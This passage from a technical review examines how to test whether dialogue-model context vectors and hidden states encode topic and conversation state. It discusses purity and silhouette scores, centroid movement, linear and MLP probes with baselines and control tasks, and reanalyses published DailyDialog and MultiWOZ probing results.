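The tester can avoid these problems by asking about the vectors themselves. The simplest check is nearest-neighbour purity, the average share of a conversation's $k$ nearest neighbours that have the same topic label:

$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i} \frac{\text{number of the } k \text{ nearest neighbours of } i \text{ with the topic of } i}{k}$$

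A work conversation contributes 0.8 if four of its five nearest neighbours are also about work. Vectors from different turns of the same conversation must not count as neighbours, because they are similar for trivial reasons.

Testers should compare purity with a chance baseline. On the full DailyDialog dataset, randomly chosen neighbours would share a conversation's topic about 22% of the time overall, 33% for conversations about relationships and 14% for those about work. A purity of 0.35 would be barely above chance for relationships but well above it for work, so testers should report each topic separately.

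A topic can have high purity whether it forms one group or many. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) describes a fibre-tract dataset in which one class consisted of several separate groups. Nearly all the neighbours of its members belonged to the same class, but there were few links across the class as a whole. "Ordinary life" may well be split in the same way, since a conversation about a haircut has little in common with one about a broken washing machine.

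The silhouette score measures how distinct the topics are as whole groups. For conversation $i$, let $a_i$ be the average distance to other conversations on its topic and $b_i$ the average distance to conversations on the nearest other topic:

$$S_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}$$

The score is close to 1 for compact, well-separated topics, about 0 when topics barely differ, and negative for a conversation that lies closer to another topic than to its own. In the example with the extra dimensions, it drops from 0.9 to 0.005 while the map stays the same. Purity would be perfect both times, because each conversation's nearest neighbours remain the same. Together, the two scores show that topic determines the neighbours but accounts for very little of the distance.

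To test whether a score could be due to chance, the tester shuffles the topic labels among the conversations and recalculates the score. If none of 999 shuffles reaches the real score, the p-value is 1 in 1,000. The labels must move between whole conversations, because shuffling them between individual turns would break up the similarity within a conversation and make almost any score look significant. With thousands of conversations, even a weak link to topic will pass this test, so the size of the score matters more than its p-value.

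None of these checks deals with the objection that the vectors might reflect only vocabulary. For that, the tester needs a second set of vectors from the same conversations, made without the dialogue model. A simple choice is the average of the word vectors:

$$v_i = \frac{1}{N_i} \sum_{n=1}^{N_i} u(w_{i,n})$$

Here $u(w)$ is the vector for word $w$, and $N_i$ is the number of words in conversation $i$. This average ignores word order, who is speaking and how the conversation develops. The tester maps and scores these averages in the same way as the context vectors. If purity is 0.60 for the context vectors and 0.58 for the averages, the dialogue model has added almost nothing to what the words alone provide. If the averages reach only 0.40, the model has done something useful with the words, though perhaps only by giving more weight to "hotel" than to "the". Testing averages that also give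 more weight to rare words would help to check this. Piccini and Spanakis could easily have compared their context vectors with word averages, because their chatbots already used word2vec vectors as input.

### Measuring movement towards a topic

To test movement, the tester first averages the context vectors of the conversations on each topic $k$ to get a centroid, $c_k$. The tester then takes conversations that were not used to compute the centroids, adds the same sentence to each, and records the context vector before and after. The movement toward topic $k$, written $r_k$, is the reduction in the vector's distance to $c_k$, the same measure that Piccini and Spanakis used.

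This measure can be misleading on its own, because a vector that moves towards the middle of all the conversations also gets closer to any topic whose centroid is near the middle.

Suppose a context vector has two numbers and there are three equally common topics. Their centroids are (8, −1) for tourism, (−8, −1) for work and (0, 2) for ordinary life, so the overall mean is (0, 0). One conversation about work has the context vector (−8, −6). In the test, this vector moves to (−4, −3) if the next sentence is "I don't know" and to (4, −3) if the next sentence is about booking a flight.

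| | After "I don't know" | After the flight sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Approach to tourism | 4.6 | 12.3 |
| Approach to work | 0.5 | −7.2 |
| Approach to ordinary life | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Approach to the overall mean | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Cosine with tourism (before: −0.72) | −0.72 | 0.87 |
| Cosine with work (before: 0.87) | 0.87 | −0.72 |

Judging by the topics alone, "I don't know" has moved the conversation towards ordinary life. In fact the vector has gone straight towards the overall mean and stopped halfway. The last two rows make this clear. They contain the cosine of the angle between the conversation and a topic, as seen from the overall mean $\bar{s}$:

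$$\cos_k = \frac{(s - \bar{s}) \cdot (c_k - \bar{s})}{\lVert s - \bar{s} \rVert \, \lVert c_k - \bar{s} \rVert}$$

A vector that moves straight towards the mean gets shorter, but its direction and cosines stay the same. After "I don't know", the conversation still points towards work, but more weakly. The flight sentence brings it just as close to the mean but reverses its direction, so it now points towards tourism. A tester should report both the approach to the mean and the change in cosine. The cosine becomes erratic when either the vector or the centroid is very close to the mean, which is a problem for a topic such as ordinary life.

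Researchers can also measure how far apart the test conversations remain after they all receive the same sentence. If their average distance from one another drops to a tenth of what it was, the sentence has overwritten most of what set them apart, wherever on the map they end up.

The choice of sentences determines what the test can show. A question about a flight to China and a hotel is full of tourism words, so the vector would move towards tourism even if it merely kept a running average of the vocabulary. A better sentence implies the topic without its usual words, such as "We get there on Saturday and have the place to ourselves for two weeks". A sentence that uses tourism words but has nothing to do with a holiday, such as "My brother's band is called Hotel China", is just as informative. If the vector moves towards tourism after the sentence about Saturday but not after the one about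 the band, it reflects more than vocabulary. The averaged word vectors can also serve as a check, since a good test sentence moves the context vector towards the topic without moving the average.

One sentence per topic isn't enough. Adding it to 150 conversations gives a precise estimate of that sentence's effect, but little information about other sentences on the same topic. The tester should write perhaps twenty sentences per topic before looking at any results, plus some neutral ones of similar length to measure how far the vector moves after any sentence at all.

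All these distances should be measured in the full space. For testers who also want to show the movement on a map, Hasan and colleagues point to existing measures that compare how much each vector changes in the full space with how far its point moves on the map.

### The 2019 movement figures reconsidered

Piccini and Spanakis reported average shifts of 13.5 units towards ordinary life after "I don't know" and 17.1 towards tourism after the flight sentence. These were probably distances on the t-SNE map, since two of the model's context vectors can be at most 20 apart in the full space if they have 100 dimensions.

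With a maximum distance of 20, the average conversation would have had to start at least 17.1 units from the tourism centroid and end no more than 2.9 units from it. Such a shift would be remarkable even with 300 dimensions. If the numbers in the vectors were spread evenly between −1 and 1, two unrelated vectors would typically be about 14 units apart in 300 dimensions and about 8 in 100. It is still an inference that the shifts were measured on the map, but it fits the order of the study, which had just used average positions on the map to follow a single conversation.

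If the inference is right, the figures have all the weaknesses of long distances on a t-SNE map. De Bodt and colleagues recommend removing the tick marks from the axes of such maps, because the marks suggest that readers can measure distances. Piccini and Spanakis also don't explain how they placed the new vectors on the map, and standard t-SNE has no rule for adding new points.

With five topics there are ten pairs to compare for each sentence, so some small p-values could arise by chance. Holm's method corrects for this by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by 10, the next with 0.05 divided by 9, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. For each sentence, the table lists the four pairs that include the expected topic, which have the four smallest p-values.

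| Rank | "I don't know": ordinary life against | Flight sentence: tourism against | Limit for ten comparisons | Limit for four comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tourism, 0.001 | school, 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.0125 |
| 2 | work, 0.007 | relationship, 0.009 | 0.0056 | 0.0167 |
| 3 | school, 0.009 | ordinary life, 0.01 | 0.0063 | 0.0250 |
| 4 | relationship, 0.03 | work, 0.02 | 0.0071 | 0.0500 |

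After correction for ten comparisons, one of the four pairs remains significant for each sentence. For the flight sentence, this result is uncertain because the rounded p-value of 0.005 equals the significance threshold.

Correcting for ten comparisons may be too strict, however. Piccini and Spanakis expected a particular topic to stand out for each sentence. If they had planned from the start to compare only that topic with the other four, all eight results would still be significant after the smaller correction. They published the full table of ten pairs and do not describe such a plan, so correcting for ten is safer, but the correction alone doesn't refute their finding.

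The p-values are surprisingly large for 150 conversations. If most conversations had moved about 13.5 units towards ordinary life and hardly at all towards the other topics, the test should have produced p-values far below 0.03. Individual conversations probably reacted very differently to the same sentence, which can't be seen from the averages.

A bigger problem for the "I don't know" result is that ordinary life lies near the middle of the map. Its conversations are scattered all over, so their average position is fairly central, while the other four topics occupy the four quadrants. If those four topics were at the corners of a square, each 13.5 units from ordinary life at the centre, and an equal number of conversations moved from each corner to the centre, every conversation would end up 13.5 units closer to ordinary life. On average, the conversations would move only 2.8 units closer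 to each of the other topics, because those leaving a topic's corner would offset most of the gain from the others. Piccini and Spanakis reported 13.5 for ordinary life and between −4.5 and 3 for the other topics. Unequal numbers of conversations per topic could account for the lower values. Movement towards the centre alone could therefore produce much the same result, without the model treating "I don't know" as a sign of ordinary life.

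The flight sentence gives the stronger of the two results. Tourism lies near a corner of the map, so a general drift to the centre would not bring conversations 17.1 units closer to it. However, a vector that only follows vocabulary would move in the same way.

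## Training a classifier to read topic and state

Context vectors can encode a label without forming visible groups, so the next step is to train a probe, a classifier that predicts the label from the vectors. The probe's accuracy means little by itself, because it can succeed by picking up vocabulary or guessing the most common label. Much of the work therefore goes into measuring how well the same probe does without the trained dialogue model.

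### The probing procedure

The tester freezes the weights of a trained dialogue model so that the model can't learn the labels during the test. The tester then saves the model's context vectors from labelled conversations, one per conversation to test for topic or one per turn to test for state.

In an HRED or a plain encoder-decoder, testers save the context vector. Models with attention have a hidden state for every word, and testers usually average these, which is called pooling. Saleh, Deutsch and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Neural Dialog Models for Conversational Understanding*, averaged the earlier utterances and the latest utterance separately, then joined the two averages into one longer vector so that the probe could distinguish old information from new. Wu and Xiong (2020), in *Probing Task-Oriented Dialogue Representation from Language Models*, found that for models like GPT-2,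 the average over all positions worked better than the last hidden state alone. Such an average shows what is available across all the positions that the reply can draw on, but it is not a context vector, because the model never computes it.

Next, the tester splits the data into training and test sets for the probe, keeping all turns of a conversation in the same set. If turn 3 of a conversation were in the training set and turn 4 in the test set, the probe could score well just by recognising the conversation, since the two turns usually share a topic and most slot values. Ideally, the dialogue model was not trained on any of these conversations either, because it may partly memorise its training data, and a probe trained on memorised conversations may fail on new ones.

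The simplest probe is logistic regression, also called a linear probe:

$$P(\text{topic } k \mid s) = \frac{\exp(a_k \cdot s + b_k)}{\sum_j \exp(a_j \cdot s + b_j)}$$

Here $s$ is the saved vector, and each topic $k$ has its own weights $a_k$ and constant $b_k$. Training adjusts these parameters to make the correct topics probable. With 300 numbers per vector and ten topics, the probe has 3,010 parameters. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) first computes a layer of intermediate values from $s$. With 1,000 intermediate values, it has about 311,000 parameters and can learn much more complicated rules.

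When a turn can have several labels at once, such as several slots, the probe makes a separate yes-or-no decision about each. The usual score is then micro-averaged F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of labels the probe predicted correctly, $FP$ the number it predicted incorrectly, and $FN$ the number it missed. If every turn has exactly one label and the probe always predicts one label, this score equals accuracy.

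Finally, the tester repeats the test with simpler baselines. One always guesses the most common label, another uses averaged word vectors, and a third uses vectors from the same network before training, when its weights are still random. The tester also trains a classifier on the trained network's vectors with random labels.

### Topic in six small dialogue models

Saleh and colleagues built a recurrent encoder-decoder, a recurrent encoder-decoder with attention and a transformer, each in two sizes. They trained the small models, which had about 14 million parameters, only on DailyDialog. They trained the large ones, which had about 70 million, first on Wikipedia, treating paragraphs as conversations and sentences as utterances, and then on DailyDialog. The probe was a two-layer MLP. For the topic task, they used conversations from DailyDialog's test set, which they had not used to train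 the models.

Always guessing the most common topic gives 34.7% accuracy. Averages of GloVe vectors, which are word vectors trained separately from the dialogue models, gave 54.0% with the small models' vocabulary and 54.3% with the large models'. The table shows the probe's accuracy (%) with each model's own vectors.

| Model | Word vectors, averaged | Encoder state | Both together | Encoder state, after training on shuffled conversations |
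|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small recurrent | 55.4 | 56.8 | 57.3 | 56.8 |
| Small recurrent with attention | 55.1 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 59.3 |
| Small transformer | 62.3 | 55.4 | 59.6 | 63.8 |
| Large recurrent | 52.3 | 61.0 | 61.4 | 65.4 |
| Large recurrent with attention | 55.7 | 63.0 | 62.3 | 65.4 |
| Large transformer | 51.5 | 64.1 | 62.9 | 64.2 |

The probe scores about 54% with averaged word vectors, compared with about 35% for guessing, and the best encoder state adds another ten points. In the large models, the encoder state beat the averaged word vectors by 7 to 13 points. In the small models, the difference was slight, and it was negative for the transformer. Topic can therefore be decoded from all six encoders, but averaged word vectors also provide most of the improvement over guessing.

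In their abstract, Saleh and colleagues list determining the topic among the tasks that dialogue models struggle with. In their results, however, they call topic the one exception to the models' weak performance, because it was the only task on which the combined vectors of both small and large models consistently beat GloVe. Both can be true, because an accuracy of around 60% can be low in absolute terms and still beat the baseline, but the abstract alone is misleading about how topic compares with the other tasks.

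Saleh and colleagues offer two explanations for the exception. The topic conversations came from the same source as the training data, and a topic label applies to a whole conversation, so predicting it doesn't require relating one turn to another. The labels may also limit how high any score can go. One conversation in the topic data is about whether yoga is suitable for the speaker and how much people sweat doing it. Its label is "ordinary life", so a probe that predicted "health", which is also a DailyDialog topic, would be marked wrong.

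The other seven tasks included recognising contradictions, sentiment and the user's intent. Averaged over all eight, GloVe scored about 74%, the small models' encoder states 61–68% and the large models' 65–74%. (For the small recurrent model, the printed average of 60.2% is about four points lower than its eight task scores imply.)

The task closest to conversation state was predicting the user's current intent in the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset, where the intent often stays the same for several turns. With the small vocabulary, GloVe reached 71.2%, while the small models' encoder states reached only 47–57%. The two large recurrent models reached 72.9% and 73.6%, slightly above the 70.5% for GloVe with their vocabulary. So the large models had slight success with intent as well as topic, and pretraining on Wikipedia made a bigger difference to intent than to topic.

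Saleh and colleagues also trained a second version of each model on conversations with the utterances shuffled. This version should be worse at identifying topics if the encoder learned about them from the way conversations unfold. Topic accuracy stayed the same in one model and rose in the other five. In the small transformer, shuffling raised topic accuracy from 55.4% to 63.8% but lowered the average on the other seven tasks from 61.4% to 58.2%. The order of utterances therefore helped this transformer with the other tasks on average, but apparently not with topic.

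### How precise the topic scores are

Saleh and colleagues do not give the size of the topic test set, but it can be estimated. DailyDialog's test set has 1,000 conversations, and about 900 of them went into training the probe, which leaves about 100. For an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ conversations, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $n = 100$, this is ±9.6 percentage points. A score of 60% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 50% to 70%, a range that includes every encoder score in the table.

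Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise than this suggests, because both are tested on the same conversations. If the probes for the ordered and shuffled transformers gave different results on 30 of 100 conversations, the margin of error for their difference would be about 11 points, so the observed difference of 8.4 points could easily be due to chance.

Saleh and colleagues may instead have rotated the test portion until each of the 1,000 conversations had been tested once. They don't describe doing this, but the majority score of 34.7% would fit 347 conversations out of 1,000. In that case the margin would shrink to 3 points, and the transformer's improvement after shuffling would probably be real. Under either reading, the results show no sign that shuffling harms topic accuracy, but a test on only 100 conversations could miss a loss of a few points.

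Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Source Probing for Open-Domain Conversational Understanding*, repeated the test by training a small transformer on DailyDialog and running the same kind of two-layer probe several times. The probe scored 53.3% on topic with the averaged word vectors and 53.2% with the encoder state, so Saleh and colleagues' figure of 62.3% for the small transformer's word vectors looks like an outlier. Topic scores also varied more from run to run than scores on the other six tasks, with standard deviations of up to 2.6 points for the two-layer probe.

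Li and colleagues did confirm the advantage of pretrained encoders. They fine-tuned small versions of DialoGPT and BlenderBot, another chatbot pretrained on Reddit, and the two-layer probe read the topic from both models' hidden states with 65.2% accuracy, compared with only 52–53% from the models' averaged word vectors. When they scrambled the words within the earlier utterances and within the latest one, accuracy fell to 59.9% for BlenderBot but was still 65.4% for DialoGPT. The probe evidently reads topic better from DialoGPT's hidden states than from a plain average of its word vectors, but its accuracy hardly depends on word order.

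### Topic, slots and values in MultiWOZ

Tests for conversation state need a dataset other than DailyDialog. In *How To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, Parthasarathi, Pineau and Chandar (2020) trained five models to write the next utterance in MultiWOZ: a plain LSTM encoder-decoder, one with attention, one that also read the text backwards, an HRED and a transformer. They then used logistic regression to predict 16 kinds of label from the encoder's hidden state after each turn. The labels included the current topic, the slots and values mentioned so far, and which of five stages the conversation had reached.

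They also probed every model before training, when its weights were random. The table gives F1 scores (%) for the LSTM with attention and the transformer, before training and at the point in training where the replies had the best BLEU score. The numbers of possible labels come from a later version of the study, Parthasarathi, Pineau and Chandar (2021), *Do Encoder Representations of Generative Dialogue Models Encode Sufficient Information*.

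| What the probe predicts | Possible labels | LSTM with attention: untrained | LSTM with attention: trained | Transformer: untrained | Transformer: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current topic | 8 | 19.0 | 89.9 | 80.1 | 57.1 |
| Number of topics so far | 6 | 77.3 | 79.4 | 78.1 | 76.1 |
| Slots just mentioned | 37 | 30.0 | 67.4 | 46.1 | 30.1 |
| Values just mentioned | 1,060 | 25.3 | 40.5 | 36.1 | 23.7 |
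| All slots so far | 37 | 9.9 | 53.1 | 65.2 | 40.4 |
| All values so far | 1,060 | 2.9 | 12.8 | 46.6 | 10.4 |
| Position in the conversation | 5 | 32.7 | 57.6 | 46.7 | 39.5 |
| Next database query | 32 | 15.0 | 60.1 | 36.7 | 15.4 |

The LSTM learned to write replies without being given topic labels, but training still raised the classifier's score for reading the current topic from the hidden state, from 19.0 to 89.9. The test used 1,000 conversations, so even if each is treated as a single example, the margin of error at this level would be about 2 points. The slots and values also became easier to read, but the trained LSTM retained little of the full list of values the user had given.

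The scores for the number of topics show why probes should also be tested on an untrained network. The trained network scored 79.4 and the same network with random weights scored 77.3, so training added very little. Most conversations at most turns have probably covered the same number of topics, so a probe can do well by giving the same answer every time. This explanation is a guess, because Parthasarathi and colleagues do not report the score from always giving the most common answer.

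The trained recurrent models beat the trained transformer on most tasks, even though the transformer's replies were much closer to the human ones, as measured by BLEU (29.4, against 15.8 for the best recurrent model). Parthasarathi and colleagues concluded from this that the transformer may not be learning to understand its input.

The untrained transformer makes this conclusion doubtful. It did better than every trained model, recurrent or not, on the three tasks that require identifying all the topics, slots or values so far. Even without training, it turns each word into a fixed random vector. According to the 2021 account of the study, the researchers averaged the transformer's hidden states over all positions. This average works much like a word count, and a probe can easily learn which random directions belong to "hotel" or "cheap". The researchers used a final hidden state from the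 recurrent models, where information about earlier words may have faded over many updates. The differences between architectures may therefore partly reflect the difference between an average and a final state.

The fall in the transformer's scores during training is harder to explain. Parthasarathi and colleagues point out that its hidden states cover a much wider range of values than those of the recurrent models, about 40 times as wide after training. They suggest that the wider range helps the transformer retain details for predicting words but makes it harder for the model to generalise from a small dataset.

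The probe's training may also be part of the problem. Parthasarathi and colleagues trained it on conversations that the dialogue model had already seen up to 25 times, depending on the model's stage of training, and tested it on new ones. If the transformer had memorised much of its training data, its hidden states for familiar and new conversations could differ enough to make the probe less accurate on the new ones. This would fit the current-topic score's further drop to 49.7 by the end of the model's training.

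When Parthasarathi and colleagues replaced logistic regression with an MLP, the trained transformer's score for the current topic fell from 57.1 to 31.7. An MLP of sufficient size can represent any rule that logistic regression can, so the topic was clearly more decodable than the MLP's score suggests. The lower score must come from the way the MLP learned, for example from overfitting. The general pattern was the same with both probes, but a low score from either one is weak evidence that the transformer had lost the information. (The 2021 version prints the MLP scores, although its text says they come from logistic regression.)

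### What happened to the HRED

After training, the HRED's average score for the current topic was 51.0, compared with 89.4–89.9 for the other recurrent models. The low score is surprising because the HRED is the only model with a context network, but the averages cover three training runs, and the results varied enormously between them.

On position in the conversation, one run probably failed completely and the other two did nearly as well as the plain LSTM, which scored 57.4. The printed average is 37.15 and the printed spread is 10.35. Scores of 0, 55.7 and 55.7 would give that average. Written as fractions, they would have a variance of 0.1035, a hundredth of the printed spread.

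If the failed run also scored 0 on the current topic, the other two runs averaged about 76, which is lower than the other recurrent models but well above the trained transformer. A score of 0 suggests a broken probe or training run rather than a vector without information, because a probe that made the same guess every time would score higher. The untrained HRED scored 0 on the current topic with logistic regression but 32.9 with the MLP. Testers should therefore look at each run separately before concluding that an architecture can't encode something.

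### Intents, dialogue acts and slots in pretrained models

In both studies, the researchers trained their own models on small dialogue datasets. Wu and Xiong instead compared twelve pretrained language models, including BERT, GPT-2, DialoGPT and several models further trained on task-oriented dialogue. They froze each model, used it to turn each utterance into one vector, and trained a single-layer classifier on these vectors.

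Dialogue acts, such as recommending a hotel or confirming a booking, were the easiest to read. Most models scored above 75% F1 on the 13 acts in MultiWOZ. Scores for the 18 slots stayed below 30%, and a few models appeared to provide no useful information. The best models overall had trained on dialogue, especially on choosing the right response from a set of candidates.

Wu and Xiong also tested the vectors without training a classifier. They sorted the utterances into between 4 and 256 clusters by position alone, then measured how well the clusters matched the human labels, using adjusted normalised mutual information:

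$$\text{ANMI} = \frac{MI - E[MI]}{\text{mean}(H(A), H(B)) - E[MI]}$$

$MI$ is the information that the clusters $A$ and the labels $B$ share, $E[MI]$ is the amount expected by chance, and $H$ measures how varied each grouping is. The score is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random grouping. The average scores over all models and numbers of clusters were 0.226 for dialogue acts, 0.193 for intents, 0.086 for domains such as hotel or train, and 0.077 for slots.

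The models' scores for intents varied widely around the averages. ConveRT, which was trained on 727 million Reddit exchanges, scored over 0.7 with 128 clusters, while most models stayed below 0.2. GPT-2 and DialoGPT were among the worst on clustering but had middling classifier scores. Their vectors contain information about the labels but do not group by them, so clustering alone would have led Wu and Xiong to underestimate these models.

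Intents and acts are easier to decode than slots, but this finding is limited as evidence about conversation state. Each vector represents one utterance, so the classifier had to recognise the slots in that utterance, not those that still applied from earlier turns. The classifier results for slots also come from the system's utterances, although user utterances are more informative about slots, scoring about 0.35 in the clustering test compared with 0.25 for system utterances. Wu and Xiong included neither a word-count baseline nor untrained networks, so it is unclear how much of the difference between acts and slots comes from the models.

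Slots and values may also score lower because there are more of them. In the tests by Parthasarathi and colleagues, MultiWOZ has 8 topics but 1,060 values. Many of those values must be rare, so the probe has few examples of each to learn from. Parthasarathi and colleagues also trained a probe to predict keywords from a speaker's profile in PersonaChat, a dataset of small talk between people with assigned personalities. There were 3,754 possible keywords, and with logistic regression no trained model scored above 0.1% F1. The vector may contain nothing about the speaker, or the probe may have had no realistic chance of learning the task.

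### Checking what the probe learned by itself

A probe with many weights can memorise arbitrary links between inputs and labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving the probe a task that has nothing to do with language. Their main task was to predict the part of speech of each word from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. In the control task, every distinct word had a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. The only way to learn these tags is to identify the word and memorise its tag. They called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

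$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on control labels}$$

| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP was only 0.1 points better than the linear probe on the real task but far better at memorising. Reducing it to ten hidden units made it more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way to limit a probe's complexity at the time, did not reliably improve selectivity. Considering selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes did slightly better on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but were more selective on the second, where individual words were apparently harder to recognise.

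*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of methods for studying the inner workings of AI models, still presents selectivity as a baseline for probe accuracy. But testers can't use the original control task unchanged for dialogue topics. In that task, a probe can learn the random tag of "hotel" in the training set and apply it in the test set, because the same words appear in both. Whole conversations don't recur, so if each one had a random topic, even a probe that memorised the entire training set would have to guess on the test set, and every probe would look selective.

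The control labels need to depend on something that recurs across conversations, such as the turn number. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes two such controls for probes on language models that solve problems in steps. The first gives all hidden states at the same step the same random label, so a probe can succeed only by using the position. The second shuffles the real labels among hidden states at the same step, which preserves any link between position and label but removes any other link between the hidden states and their labels.

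Both controls would be useful for the MultiWOZ results. Users mention more slots as a conversation goes on, and a probe can read the position in the conversation fairly well from the trained LSTM's hidden state, with a score of 57.6. Some of the LSTM's score of 53.1 for all slots mentioned so far could therefore come from a rule such as "by turn six, the user has usually named an area and a price". A tester could check this by shuffling the slot labels among conversations at the same turn, retraining the probe and seeing how much of the score remains. None of the dialogue studies ran such a test.

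*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for baselines but criticises control tasks because their random tags don't resemble language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same tag, so the ideal probe for that task only memorises each word's tag.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity was misleading. Its probe scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones, so it appeared to be the least selective probe tested, but a separate test suggested the opposite. The control relies on the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random tags, but these tags are easier to learn when the hidden state preserves each word's identity. In dialogue models, low selectivity may therefore partly reflect word identity encoded in the vector, and testers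 should compare the result with one from an untrained network before attributing it to the probe.

### Measuring how hard a label is to learn

Accuracy also doesn't measure how much training the probe needed. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes measuring this as the length of a message. Suppose two people have the same context vectors, but only one has the topic labels and wants to send them to the other. If the vectors predict the labels well, the sender needs fewer bits.

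In the version that is easiest to use, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first block goes without any help from the vectors. Both people then train the same probe on it and use the probe's predictions to shorten the next block, then retrain on everything so far. With $K$ possible labels and blocks that end at examples $t_1, t_2, \ldots, t_S$, the total length is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_i(y_{t_i+1}, \ldots, y_{t_{i+1}} \mid s_{t_i+1}, \ldots, s_{t_{i+1}})$$

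Here $p_i$ is the probability that the probe, trained on the first $t_i$ examples, assigns to the correct labels $y$ of the next block. A label with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit to encode, and one with a probability of 1/8 takes three.

For example, the topic labels for 900 conversations with ten topics might be sent in blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 500. The first block takes 332 bits. With vectors from one model, the later blocks take 2.0, 1.8 and 1.7 bits per label, for a total of 1,742 bits. With vectors from another model, they take 3.0, 2.5 and 1.7, for a total of 1,982. Both probes do equally well on the last block, so an accuracy score at that point might not separate them. But the first total is lower because the topic is easier to learn from the first model's vectors.

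Voita and Titov tested the method on Hewitt and Liang's tasks. In ELMo's lowest layer, a large MLP predicted random tags more accurately (96.3%) than parts of speech (93.7%), so accuracy alone would suggest that the layer encodes random tags. But the message was longer for the random tags (302 kilobits) than for the parts of speech (173 kilobits). They also found that message length changed little across ten probe designs, while accuracy varied more.

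This measure would suit the tests for slots and values. The code length per label should keep falling as the probe gets more examples if the score of 12.8 for all values so far is low because many values are rare, but it should level off early if the LSTM's hidden state lacks the values. A plot of the probe's score against the amount of training data would show the same thing and takes no extra work once the tester has trained the probe on each block.

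### Linear or stronger probes

Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. Li and colleagues argue that the two-layer MLP underestimates dialogue models because its only input is a simple average. They instead freeze the encoder and retrain the model's decoder to generate the label. The decoder can attend separately to the earlier utterances, the latest utterance and the whole conversation. With this probe, topic accuracy from encoder states rose from 53.2% to 63.1% for the small transformer and from 65.2% to 71.3% for BlenderBot.

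However, a stronger probe can also be more accurate on poor input. Li and colleagues ran both probes on random word vectors, which identify each word but contain no other information about language. The table compares topic accuracy (%) from these vectors with accuracy from the encoder states.

| Model | Two-layer probe: random word vectors | Two-layer probe: encoder state | Gap | Retrained decoder: random word vectors | Retrained decoder: encoder state | Gap |
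|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 39.8 | 53.2 | 13.4 | 37.2 | 63.1 | 25.9 |
| BlenderBot, small | 40.1 | 65.2 | 25.1 | 47.7 | 71.3 | 23.6 |
| DialoGPT, small | 42.2 | 65.2 | 23.0 | 52.2 | 66.7 | 14.5 |

For the transformer, the stronger probe nearly doubled the gap between the model's vectors and random vectors, so the two-layer probe probably missed information about topic. For BlenderBot the gap hardly changed, and for DialoGPT it shrank because the stronger probe did much better on random vectors. On the MultiWOZ task of recognising what the user is doing, such as requesting a taxi, the retrained decoder scored 94.2% with random word vectors and 95.4% with the transformer's encoder states, so a score of 95% is almost no evidence about the encoder.

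A frozen encoder can make a label easier to read, but it can't add information about the label that was missing from the text. Only a probe of limited power can detect that the label has become easier to read, because with an ideal probe and unlimited data, the text itself would do at least as well as any hidden state. Still, a simple classifier may not give the best estimate of how much information a vector shares with a label, which is a good argument for strong probes that Wu and Xiong take from *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*.

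A linear probe is a natural choice for an HRED because the decoder also starts with a linear step, multiplying the context vector by the matrix $D_0$. If a linear probe can read the topic, the decoder could also extract it in that step if $D_0$ has suitable weights. In a transformer, hidden states from early and middle layers still pass through several non-linear layers before the model outputs a word. A failed linear probe at those layers is therefore weaker evidence about what the model could use, so testers have more reason to try a small MLP too, with the same baselines for both.

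## Whether a reading stays valid as a conversation goes on

A linear probe's weights stay fixed after training, but the hidden states it reads may change a great deal as a conversation gets longer. This was a minor concern in the DailyDialog and MultiWOZ studies because they trained their probes on whole conversations or on turns from every stage. It is a bigger concern with large language models, where researchers may train a probe on short prompts, because single questions are much easier to label, and then apply it to a conversation of ten turns or more.

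Suppose the first number in a toy model's context vector is 1 when the user wants a cheap hotel and −1 when the user wants an expensive one. A probe trained on opening turns learns to use that number. If the second number encodes this information by turn ten instead, the old probe performs at chance, while a new probe trained on turn ten is always right. If the first number has changed sign, the old probe is always wrong. Accuracy well below chance therefore suggests that the information is still there but with its sign reversed. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for prompts that differ in wording. Probes could recover which answer a model was leaning towards under each wording, but the coordinates of that information changed between wordings.

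Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, found that probes trained on single questions can fall to chance or below when applied to conversations. They worked with language models of 8 to 12 billion parameters and trained the probes to predict whether a question could be answered. They then generated 423 conversations in which the user reveals the details of a task one turn at a time, and labelled each turn by whether the user had supplied enough to solve the task, which is a simple kind of conversation state. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random unanswerable case above a random answerable one, so 0.5 is chance. The probes averaged 0.94 or higher on single questions like those used in training, but scored between 0.20 and 0.55 on the conversations in the middle and late layers of three of the four models. The probes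 usually classed the task as solvable one or two turns too early.

Training new probes on the conversations restored scores to between 0.925 and 0.935, but the fraction of the conversation completed predicted the label about as well (0.934). When Kamiński and colleagues compared only turns with the same number, the new probes averaged about 0.80, and a classifier that used only the words in the user's messages scored 0.79. Retraining therefore showed that the information could be decoded at those turns, but not that the model had computed anything beyond what was already evident from the words.

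### A factuality probe over a whole conversation

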